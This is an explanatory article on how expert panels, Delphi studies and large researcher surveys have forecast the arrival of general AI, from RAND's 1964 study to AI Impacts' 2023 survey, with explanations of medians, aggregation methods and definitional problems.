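# How expert panels and foresight studies forecast the arrival of general AI

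## What a forecast of general AI consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, unlike a chess program, which beats people at chess but can do nothing else. Since the 1960s, researchers have asked panels of experts, either once or at intervals, when AGI will arrive. Governments and research institutes also write foresight studies, which describe several possible futures, often as scenarios, and don't have to assign them probabilities.

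A panel forecast has five parts. The organisers define an event, choose the people to ask and word a question. Each person answers with a probability or a date, and the organisers combine the answers into one figure. Newspapers usually report only that figure. A different definition or wording can move it by decades, even when nobody has changed their mind about the technology.

### From an event to a number

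The event is the hardest part to pin down. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, point out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many of them make up "most". (Language models drafted most of the report's text, and the researchers directed and checked it.)

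The ambiguity had practical effects in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company said the model likely marked the onset of AGI. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not officially calling it AGI, though its president, Greg Brockman, personally thought "we're there". Musser interviewed researchers that month for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, and they disagreed about what counts as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. By his standard, a forecast of "AGI by 2026" was right. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before companies took up the term, thinks a truly intelligent system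 would not need to read the entire internet first, so by his standard the forecast was wrong.

Careful forecasters therefore write resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether the event has happened, and since 2023 several groups have tried to make those conditions measurable. But precise conditions can make a forecast depend on side issues. In *broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of AI able to replace 99% of the jobs that people now do fully remotely, a fairly crisp event that other forecasters have used. Anyone forecasting that date has to work out how hard the last one percent of jobs will be to automate, and some of those may stay with humans only because the law requires a person to be responsible. Ord cares more about the date by which preparations for very powerful AI must be complete, so he uses a loose threshold, roughly AI that could take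 over the world if its goals went wrong and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. A reader of his essay objected that people will argue for years over whether such a line has been crossed. That is a strong objection for anyone who wants to score forecasts afterwards, but it matters less to someone deciding which projects to start now.

A forecast also depends on who is asked. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, takes the position that nobody is an expert on this question and that each group of forecasters has different weaknesses. Company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but their need to raise money may bias their forecasts. Published AI researchers understand the technology, but a specialist in one kind of algorithm may not be especially good at judging trends across the whole field. People who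 do well in forecasting tournaments have shown skill at predicting near-term political and economic events, which may not carry over to something unprecedented and decades away.

Collecting numerical forecasts from respondents is called elicitation. A researcher can ask a fixed-year question ("How likely is general AI by 2040?") or a fixed-probability question ("By which year is general AI 50% likely?"). A perfectly consistent respondent would reveal the same belief either way. The organisers then combine the answers into a single result using an aggregation rule, such as taking the middle answer.

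Ajeya Cotra's forecast about software engineering, which she made on 14 January 2026 and looks back at in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), has most of these parts. She forecast the task time horizon, which is the length of task, counted in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. She expected the best system at the end of 2026 to have a task time horizon of about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Her forecast horizon, meaning how far ahead she was looking, was under a year, and an outside organisation measures the quantity she forecast. Forecasts of AGI look much further ahead, to an event that has no agreed measure.

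### The probability curve and the median year

A forecaster who is unsure when AGI will arrive spreads probability over many years. This spread is usually drawn as a cumulative probability curve, with years along the horizontal axis. The height of the curve above each year is the probability that AGI will have arrived by then. The curve can rise or stay level but never fall, because if AGI has arrived by 2040, it has also arrived by 2041. It need not reach 100%, since the forecaster may think AGI might never arrive.

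The median year is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. The forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before that point as it is to come later or never. An average year would be less useful, because anyone who gives any probability to "never" has no date to average for that case.

An invented forecaster, writing at the end of 2026, gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 75% by 2070. Newspapers could fairly report that she thinks AGI is possible within four years, that she puts it two decades away, since her median year is 2045, or that she sees a one-in-four chance of no AGI before 2070. "Expert predicts AGI in 2045" would be a poor summary, because she thinks AGI is very unlikely to arrive in that particular year. If her probability rises in a straight line between 2030 and 2045, the 15 years share 40 percentage points, so each has a chance of less than 3%.

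Her median will also move as time passes without AGI, even if she learns nothing else. Suppose AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030. She has to drop the 10% she gave to the years now past and rescale the remaining 90% to 100%. Her probability of AGI by 2045 becomes 40 divided by 90, or about 44%, and her new median is 2050, the year by which her old forecast gave a 55% chance. A headline could say that she had pushed AGI back by five years, although the change comes only from ruling out the years that have passed.

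Real curves tend to be lopsided, which makes the choice of summary matter more. Ord describes one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AGI early, that covers the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year (the mode) is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030. The middle 80% of the probability runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord notes that a minister who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five, and will miss the one-in-ten chance that AGI arrives within a year and the one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 25 years.

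Several newspapers compared the old modal year from Kokotajlo's group with its newer median figures and reported a delay. The group complained about this in early 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group's forecasts had moved somewhat later, but part of the reported delay was only the gap between the mode and the median of a lopsided distribution.

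### Three different events

Two forecasters' curves can be compared only if they describe the same event. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that people conflate as AGI. The capability first exists when some system can do the work, probably inside the company that built it, where outsiders may be unable to confirm it. Deployment comes when firms have built that capability into widely used products and routines. Societal transformation begins when productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states change measurably.

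The gaps between these events can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing did not rise until two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may spread much faster, because a company can deliver software to everyone at once over the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable systems might speed up their own deployment. But the ChatGPT figure is evidence about the step from capability to use. It is little evidence of how long firms take to reorganise their work around a new tool, which was the slow step in electrification.

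A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Which date matters depends on the decision. A government worried about dangerous uses has to plan around the date when the capability exists, since harm can come before wide deployment. A government planning schools and retraining can watch the labour market instead. The UK Government Office for Science made a similar distinction in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which treats job losses and adoption as separate uncertainties because the earlier version of the scenarios had confused how widely people use AI with how it affects employment.

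### Forecasts and scenarios

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, while a scenario describes a possible future in enough connected detail that a reader can think through living or governing in it. The Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030, ranging from a slowdown in AI progress to a sudden acceleration, and treated estimating their likelihood as outside the scope of the work. Officials can test an existing policy against each one. If none of the five comes about, the office will not have been wrong in the way a forecaster would be after giving a 95% chance to something that never happened.

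Some studies assign probabilities to the scenarios they describe. The appliedAI Institute's *preparing for the age of ai* gives three projections for the next 36 months: a plateau (5%), continued progress at the present pace (50%) and faster progress (45%). *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, doesn't assign such probabilities to its plot, and many readers took it for a prediction. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), one of the scenario's authors explained that they had tried to write what they thought most likely on the most important points, then added details they knew to be individually unlikely. A detailed story is unlikely to come true in full even when each detail is likely, since ten independent details with an 80% chance each have only about an 11% chance of all coming true.

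Sarma and colleagues also want officials to treat probability forecasts more like scenarios, and to prepare for AGI as defence planners prepare for an attack, without first agreeing on how probable it is. This seems a sensible reason not to wait for consensus. But a planner with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on each contingency, which seems hard to do without at least a rough idea of the odds.

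### Agents, continual learning and neuro-symbolic AI

When panels discuss what AI still lacks, three lines of research come up often enough to need explaining here.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using the result of each to choose the next, whereas a simple chatbot only answers messages. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can carry out a job with many steps across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs, as Franzen describes.

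Continual learning is a system's ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skills after its initial training. But training a model on new tasks can sharply reduce its performance on old ones, which *Beyond Static Models* (2026) and the wider literature call catastrophic forgetting. Researchers want a system that avoids this and uses what it already knows to learn new tasks faster.

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from messy data, with explicit rules, logic or formal solvers, which allow exact reasoning but fail when information is incomplete. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews a common design in which a language model translates a problem from ordinary language into a formal one and a separate solver works out the answer. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Marra, Genevès and colleagues consider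 such methods already central to developing the most advanced models, which use theorem provers and proof checkers in training and when solving problems.

### What AI systems could do in late 2026

Much of the evidence about current systems comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests them and measures their task time horizon. In March 2024, the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, succeeding about half the time. By February 2026, the task length had risen to 12 hours, according to the Government Office for Science. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal's report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), put the length at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months.

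Difficulty does not rise evenly with these task lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR-style results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is a much easier step for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

AI systems are weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

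AI systems had also begun to speed up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from a METR investigation that the AI company Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. The investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is difficult for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

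## Delphi studies and the first polls of AI researchers, 1964 to 2013

Between June 1963 and January 1964, RAND gave experts in six fields a series of questionnaires about the next 50 years. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the exercise. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions without meeting. Between rounds, the organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers, without names, and each expert can then revise their own.

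Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least once. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants. Engineers, physical scientists and mathematicians made up most of the group, but it also included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Machine intelligence came up mainly in the small automation panel, which returned 10 questionnaires in the first round and 19 in the last.

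### The four rounds

In the first round, Gordon and Helmer asked open questions. They asked the science panel, for example, to list inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, and sorted the replies into 49 items. In the second round, panellists spread their probability for each item over a series of time periods. The organisers used these to work out the year by which each panellist thought the item 50% likely, then took the median and quartiles of those years. The middle half of the answers lies between the quartiles, so a narrow range means that most people agree.

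In the third round, the organisers told the panel where it already agreed. On disputed items, they asked anyone with an unusually early or late date to give a reason. In the fourth round, panellists saw the majority's view alongside the minority's reasons, then gave two final dates, one by which they thought the event was 50% likely to have happened and one by which they thought it was 90% likely.

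### What the panel forecast for machines

The automation panel's median dates for grammatically correct automatic translation, and for office automation that would displace a quarter of the workforce, fell between 1974 and 1979. The panel expected widespread automatic decision-making in industrial and national planning by 1979, and robots that collected refuse and did household chores between 1979 and 1990. Almost every panellist thought unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval.

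One item came close to a forecast of AGI. It began as "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and the panel disagreed so widely about it that the upper quartile was "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked instead about a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median forecast was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round they specified that "understands" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000. One argument for an early date was that researchers would soon solve general pattern recognition.

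Gordon and Helmer present this as an example of clearer wording helping a panel agree. That seems right for the last two rounds. But the first change in wording also replaced the event with a much easier one, since a machine could do well on a written test long before it was the most significant intelligence on earth. The panel had mostly answered a different question by the end, so someone who saw only the first and last results might wrongly think it had given up its doubts about machine intelligence.

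Panellists also disagreed more about events they expected further in the future. Across the panels, the lower quartile was on average about two-thirds as many years away as the median, and the upper quartile about five-thirds as many. An event with a median date of 2000, then 36 years away, would typically have quartiles of about 1988 and 2024.

### What anonymity and feedback can correct, and what they can spoil

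Delphi is meant to replace meetings, where a persuasive or famous participant can sway the others and people are reluctant to abandon a view they have defended in public. Anonymous questionnaires reduce these pressures, while the summaries still let panellists learn from each other's reasons.

Panellists may move towards each other's estimates without learning anything. In the 1964 study, the final range between quartiles was typically five-eighths as wide as the original one, and about three-quarters as wide on the automation panel. Gordon and Helmer accepted that telling people what the majority thinks puts mild pressure on them to join it. *Delphi Critique*, a later book on the method, discusses this problem as "specious consensus" and compares it to the autokinetic effect, in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who hear each other's estimates of how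 far it moved tend to settle on a common figure, although the light hasn't moved. The book also discusses accountability, which anonymity weakens because a panellist whose name is never attached to a forecast loses nothing by answering carelessly.

Only 15% of participants in the 1964 automation panel answered all four questionnaires, and 42% answered just one. Gordon and Helmer thought this turnover had made agreement harder to reach. It also means that the range of answers could have narrowed by the last round without anyone changing their mind, because many of the respondents were new.

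Some evidence suggests that feedback helps. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey reports that accuracy improved from round to round where RAND could check the answers, and that most of the convergence came between the first and second rounds. Questions with checkable answers are a favourable case, though, because some panellists may know more than others and can pull the group towards the right answer. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a panel on AGI may have no better-informed members. This has changed little since the 1960s, and in 2026 Sarma and colleagues still list the lack of resolved forecasts for checking forecasters' records among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

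### What came of the 1964 study

Many of the forecasts came true, including those of artificial organs and oral contraceptives, according to RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020). Others were far too optimistic, especially about space. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the forecasts for 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon, and their summary for 2000 included people landing on Mars. No machine could read an IQ test and score above 150 in 1990 either. The automation panel also wrongly expected household robots to be in widespread use before software could answer printed questions.

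The study was still influential. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* traces much of the early momentum of futures research to the studies that RAND and the company TRW ran in the mid-1960s, which many other organisations copied. Helmer co-founded a research institute in 1968, and the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* credits him with replacing the guesses of isolated futurists with panels of diverse experts. Enthusiasm then cooled somewhat. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports that when researchers went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast, they found that the forecasts had been over-optimistic and that many of the contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

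Researchers still use Delphi to study AGI. Real-Time Delphi, a modern form that Gordon helped to develop, has no separate rounds. Participants see the group's current answers and can revise their own at any time. In the obituary *A great gentle Giant has left us*, Glenn (2024) recalls that Gordon was still analysing a Real-Time Delphi on AGI at the end of his life, aged 93.

### Polls and a panel, 1972 to 2011

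Most of the people who later polled AI researchers questioned them only once, without the repeated rounds of a Delphi study. In 1972, Donald Michie, a prominent British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence at an adult human level. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describe the scientists as participants in a lecture series at University College London.

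*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces Michie's results: 1 for 10 years, 17 for 20 years, 19 for 50 years and 25 for more than 50 years. The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. Either way, about 70% of the answers were 50 years or more. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought it negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial.

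Respondents to the next poll that Müller and Bostrom describe were even more cautious. In 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference for the 50th anniversary of the summer project there that launched AI as a field. The audience included prominent researchers, every living participant in the original project, graduate students and a few theorists. They voted with wireless devices on when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 voters, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never".

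The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) used discussion instead. In 2008 its president commissioned a 25-member panel on the long-term future of AI, led jointly by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. Many of the members met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. One group considered the pace of progress and concerns about control, another discussed which disruptive advances might come and when, and another took ethical and legal questions. The panel's brief covered the prospect of machines that surpass human intelligence, the fear that people might lose control of them, and what researchers could usefully do in advance, such as writing guidelines for research. This made the exercise closer to a foresight study than to a poll. The members also deliberated face to face, which exposed them to the social pressures that Delphi tries to avoid.

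Also in 2009, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on AGI, on paper and without anonymity. The group gave a 50% chance that a machine could pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation) by 2040, and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that 18 of the 21 also answered follow-up questions by email, which let the researchers explore the reasoning behind the estimates. In 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom got 35 responses at another conference, which drew some of the same people. The respondents' median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050.

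People who attend a conference on AGI have usually already decided that it is worth working on, so the results from 2006 and 2009 don't show that experts became much more optimistic between those years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a similar difference in their 2018 survey, in which people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at two more general AI conferences that summer.

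### Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012 and 2013

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford, wanted to get beyond such small and specialised samples, so they invited about 550 people from four groups. The first group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did no technical work, and many were sceptical of claims that AI would progress easily. The second group, most of whom did technical work, had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012. The third was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, whose members are published researchers. The fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

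Everyone got an email and up to two reminders. The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom chose a new term because they thought familiar ones, such as "human-level" or "artificial general intelligence", would put some people off or link the survey to a particular camp. They later regretted not explaining "most", which could refer to most existing professions or to the professions that most people work in. These can differ a lot because a few common jobs employ a large share of workers. Later surveys of thousands of researchers kept the name HLMI but gave it a far more demanding definition.

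For the main, fixed-probability question, respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely, assuming that science would continue without major disruption. They could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Answered | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
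| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The groups gave surprisingly similar years for a 10% and a 50% chance, considering how differently they saw the field. Still, the overall median of 2040 depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences gave 42% of the answers, and their median was 2040, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. Müller and Bostrom's summary of "2040-2050" therefore describes the results more fairly than 2040 alone.

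The choice between mean and median mattered even more. The mean for the 50% question was 2081, four decades later than the median, because a few people gave dates many centuries away and nobody could give a date before 2012. Neither figure includes people who ticked "never". Only 4% did so for the 50% question, but 16.5% did for the 90% question, so that question's median of 2075 makes the respondents as a whole look more confident than they were.

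Respondents were also less certain about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive than the 1964 panellists had been about their own topics. In the RAND study, the date given a 90% probability was typically 1.8 times as far away as the date given a 50% probability, compared with about 2.3 times for HLMI.

The groups disagreed more about what would follow HLMI. People from the AGI conferences gave a median chance of 90% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, while the most-cited authors gave 50%. The AGI group also gave an average probability of 24% that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors.

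Before giving dates, respondents ticked the research approaches they thought would contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science came first, with 48%. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. The last three soon mattered most, because today's language models depend on all of them, but most respondents left each one unticked. Respondents' choices also had no relevant correlation with their dates, which is a reason to doubt that the dates came from detailed views about how researchers would build HLMI.

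The response rate was 31%, and the biggest worry is that sceptics didn't reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. The letter to the most-cited authors urged people to answer even if they thought the exercise futile. But it also said that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a title that may well have put sceptics off.

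Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this bias by pressing 28 people who had not replied, chosen at random from the philosophy group and the most-cited authors. Three then answered: one from the philosophy group, whose 50% date was 55 years later than that group's median, and two of the most-cited authors, whose dates were earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for such a bias, but three answers are too few to settle the question. They wrote that the survey's aim was to "gauge the perception" of experts rather than to produce well-founded predictions.

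### Does the date keep receding?

Müller and Bostrom also warned that predictions about AI tend to land about 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them. They cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common. Forecasters may favor such dates because they are soon enough to interest funders but late enough that people will forget the forecast. If the expected date recedes as fast as time passes, a new forecast of "about 20 years" is little evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

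However, 95 predictions are few for a span of several decades, and they mix experts with non-experts. The polls in this section, taken of defined groups at known times, don't fit the pattern very well. The typical answer was 26 years ahead in 1964 (for the IQ-test machine), 50 years in 1972, more than 50 years in 2006, 31 years in 2009 (for the Turing test), 39 years in 2011 and about 27 years in 2012 and 2013. None of these falls between 15 and 25 years, although the first and last come close. Both the people polled and the events they forecast varied, so we can't tell from these polls whether any one group kept postponing the same date.

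Even if the predicted arrival of AGI always stayed the same number of years away, this wouldn't prove that forecasters were biased. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI depends on a single discovery, which has a 2.7% chance of coming in any given year. Her median forecast is 25 years away. If ten years pass without the discovery, her median is still 25 years away, and she has made no mistake. But a forecaster who expects steady progress towards a particular date should see that date get about a year closer every year. If it doesn't, either progress has been slower than she expected or her original date was too early.

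## Surveys of thousands of published researchers, 2016 to 2023

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI invites researchers who have recently published at a leading venue, regardless of their views on AGI, whereas Müller and Bostrom found many of their respondents at AGI conferences. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 edition drew 2,778 respondents, probably more than any earlier survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports its results alongside those from 2022. The paper gives two dates, 2047 and 2116, for what looks like almost the same event.

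### How the survey works

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, so the organisers start from conference programmes. In 2016 they invited authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 people answered. In 2022 they contacted a random half of the previous year's authors at the same conferences, and 738 people, or 17%, answered. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found 20,066 email addresses, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. The response rate was 15%, somewhat lower than in 2016.

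In the invitation, the organisers said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to open it. In 2023 they first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so they offered everyone $50. The survey took about 16 minutes. They also sent at least four reminders.

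Each respondent answered questions on a random selection of the survey's topics. The organisers also randomly gave half of the respondents fixed-year questions throughout and the other half fixed-probability questions. In 2023 this produced 1,714 usable forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 774 of the full automation of labour (FAOL) and around 250 for each of 39 narrower tasks. Because of the random assignment, a large difference between the answers to two versions of a question almost certainly comes from the wording and not from who received each version.

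Each forecast consists of three year-probability pairs. Respondents given fixed-probability questions estimated how many years it would take for the event to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Those given fixed-year questions estimated its probability within 10, 20 and 50 years. The HLMI question used 40 years instead of 50, a mistake from 2016 that the organisers kept so that they could compare editions.

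With a response rate of 15%, the sample could easily have been biased. Grace and colleagues checked by comparing public information about 369 respondents and 589 people who had not replied. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, but citation counts made no significant difference to HLMI dates. Researchers from Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and respondents who took their first degree there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. A representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

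The organisers also worried about attracting people with a special interest in AGI, but only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. People who think such forecasts are worthless and delete the email are harder to study. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), the 2024 edition gave people a link to explain why they had declined. Only 12 of the tens of thousands contacted did so, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

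### From three answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues turn each person's three answers into a full cumulative probability curve. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. Two numbers determine each curve, one for its shape and one for its scale. For each respondent, a program looks for the two numbers that make this sum as small as possible:

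(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the respondent's probabilities, t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the matching years, and F(t) is the height of the curve at year t. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so most curves miss at least one of the three answers slightly. The curve also approaches 100% over time, so it can't represent someone who thinks there is a real chance that HLMI will never come. In the 2023 survey, the team recorded "never" as 100 million years.

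The team then averages the probabilities from all the curves at each year to get the group's curve. The published date is the year in which that curve crosses 50%. Averaging the years instead would let a few very distant dates dominate, as they did in Müller and Bostrom's mean. In 2023, among people who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years away and the mean was 1,310 years away. A few extreme respondents have much less effect on an average of probabilities, because probabilities must lie between 0% and 100%.

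There are other ways to combine probabilities. Suppose three researchers' curves are at 90%, 40% and 5% in 2050. The mean is 45% and the median is 40%. Another option is the geometric mean of odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The three forecasts become odds of 9, 0.667 and 0.053. Their product is 0.316, and its cube root is 0.681. Converted back into a probability (0.681 divided by 1.681), this is about 40.5%.

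The choice hardly matters in this example. But if the most sceptical researcher says 0.1% instead of 5%, the geometric mean of odds drops to 15.4%, while the mean only falls to 43.4% and the median stays at 40%. This sensitivity is useful if she has good grounds for being so sure, but harmful if she is overconfident. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the geometric mean of odds does not work for them. In nearly every year, many of the curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and a single forecast of exactly 0% or 100% determines the group's result.

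### What the researchers forecast

In this survey, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", whereas Müller and Bostrom's definition covered only most professions. Respondents were told to ignore tasks for which being human is inherently an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

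The FAOL question was about jobs. A job counted as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL would arrive when this was true of every occupation. The instructions about jury service and feasibility were the same.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| HLMI 10% likely by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
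| HLMI 50% likely by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL 10% likely by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL 50% likely by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

(Grace and colleagues also give 2136 for the 2016 FAOL date.)

The median date for HLMI moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. The 13-year shift is too large to be chance, and the wider range of venues in 2023 doesn't explain it, since authors from the two original conferences gave almost the same HLMI date as everyone else. But respondents in 2016 gave an earlier date for a 10% chance of HLMI than respondents in 2023 did, so they were at least as open to a very early arrival, even though their median was 14 years later.

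Individual researchers disagreed widely. In the 2023 survey, the middle 70% of estimates of the chance of HLMI within 20 years ranged from 4% to 75%. The narrow band around the group's curve in the published charts measures only how precisely the survey estimates the average, so it would shrink with more respondents even if they disagreed just as much.

In 2023, respondents' median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Their median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, the same as in 2016 and 2022. Of the respondents, 38% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

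### Why the two dates are 69 years apart

The 2023 respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2047 and a 50% chance of FAOL 69 years later. The gap was even wider in 2016 and 2022. Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job better and more cheaply too. Anyone who thinks HLMI is 50% likely by 2047 should therefore think FAOL is at least 50% likely by then. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the forecasts differ.

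Both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay but contradicts those instructions. Some respondents may have imagined real workplaces anyway, because "full automation of labour" sounds like a change in the economy, but their answers don't show how many did.

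Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering the FAOL question may have allowed for wars or bans on AI research. This could explain only a small part of the gap between the two forecasts. Among people asked for the probability by fixed years, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Disruption alone would explain that difference only if respondents thought a major disruption to science was about 93% likely within 20 years.

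The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting doesn't explain it either. Adamczewski reports that respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Those asked for the chance within a fixed number of years gave a median of 50% within 40 years for HLMI, but only 10% within 50 years for FAOL.

The order of the questions looks like a better explanation. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents forecast when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. They then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and forecast a date for that too. The most common suggestions were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by science. Respondents therefore had a difficult job in mind when they reached the FAOL question. People answering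 the HLMI question had no such preparation, and "every task" may have made them think of the kind of task on which researchers already test AI.

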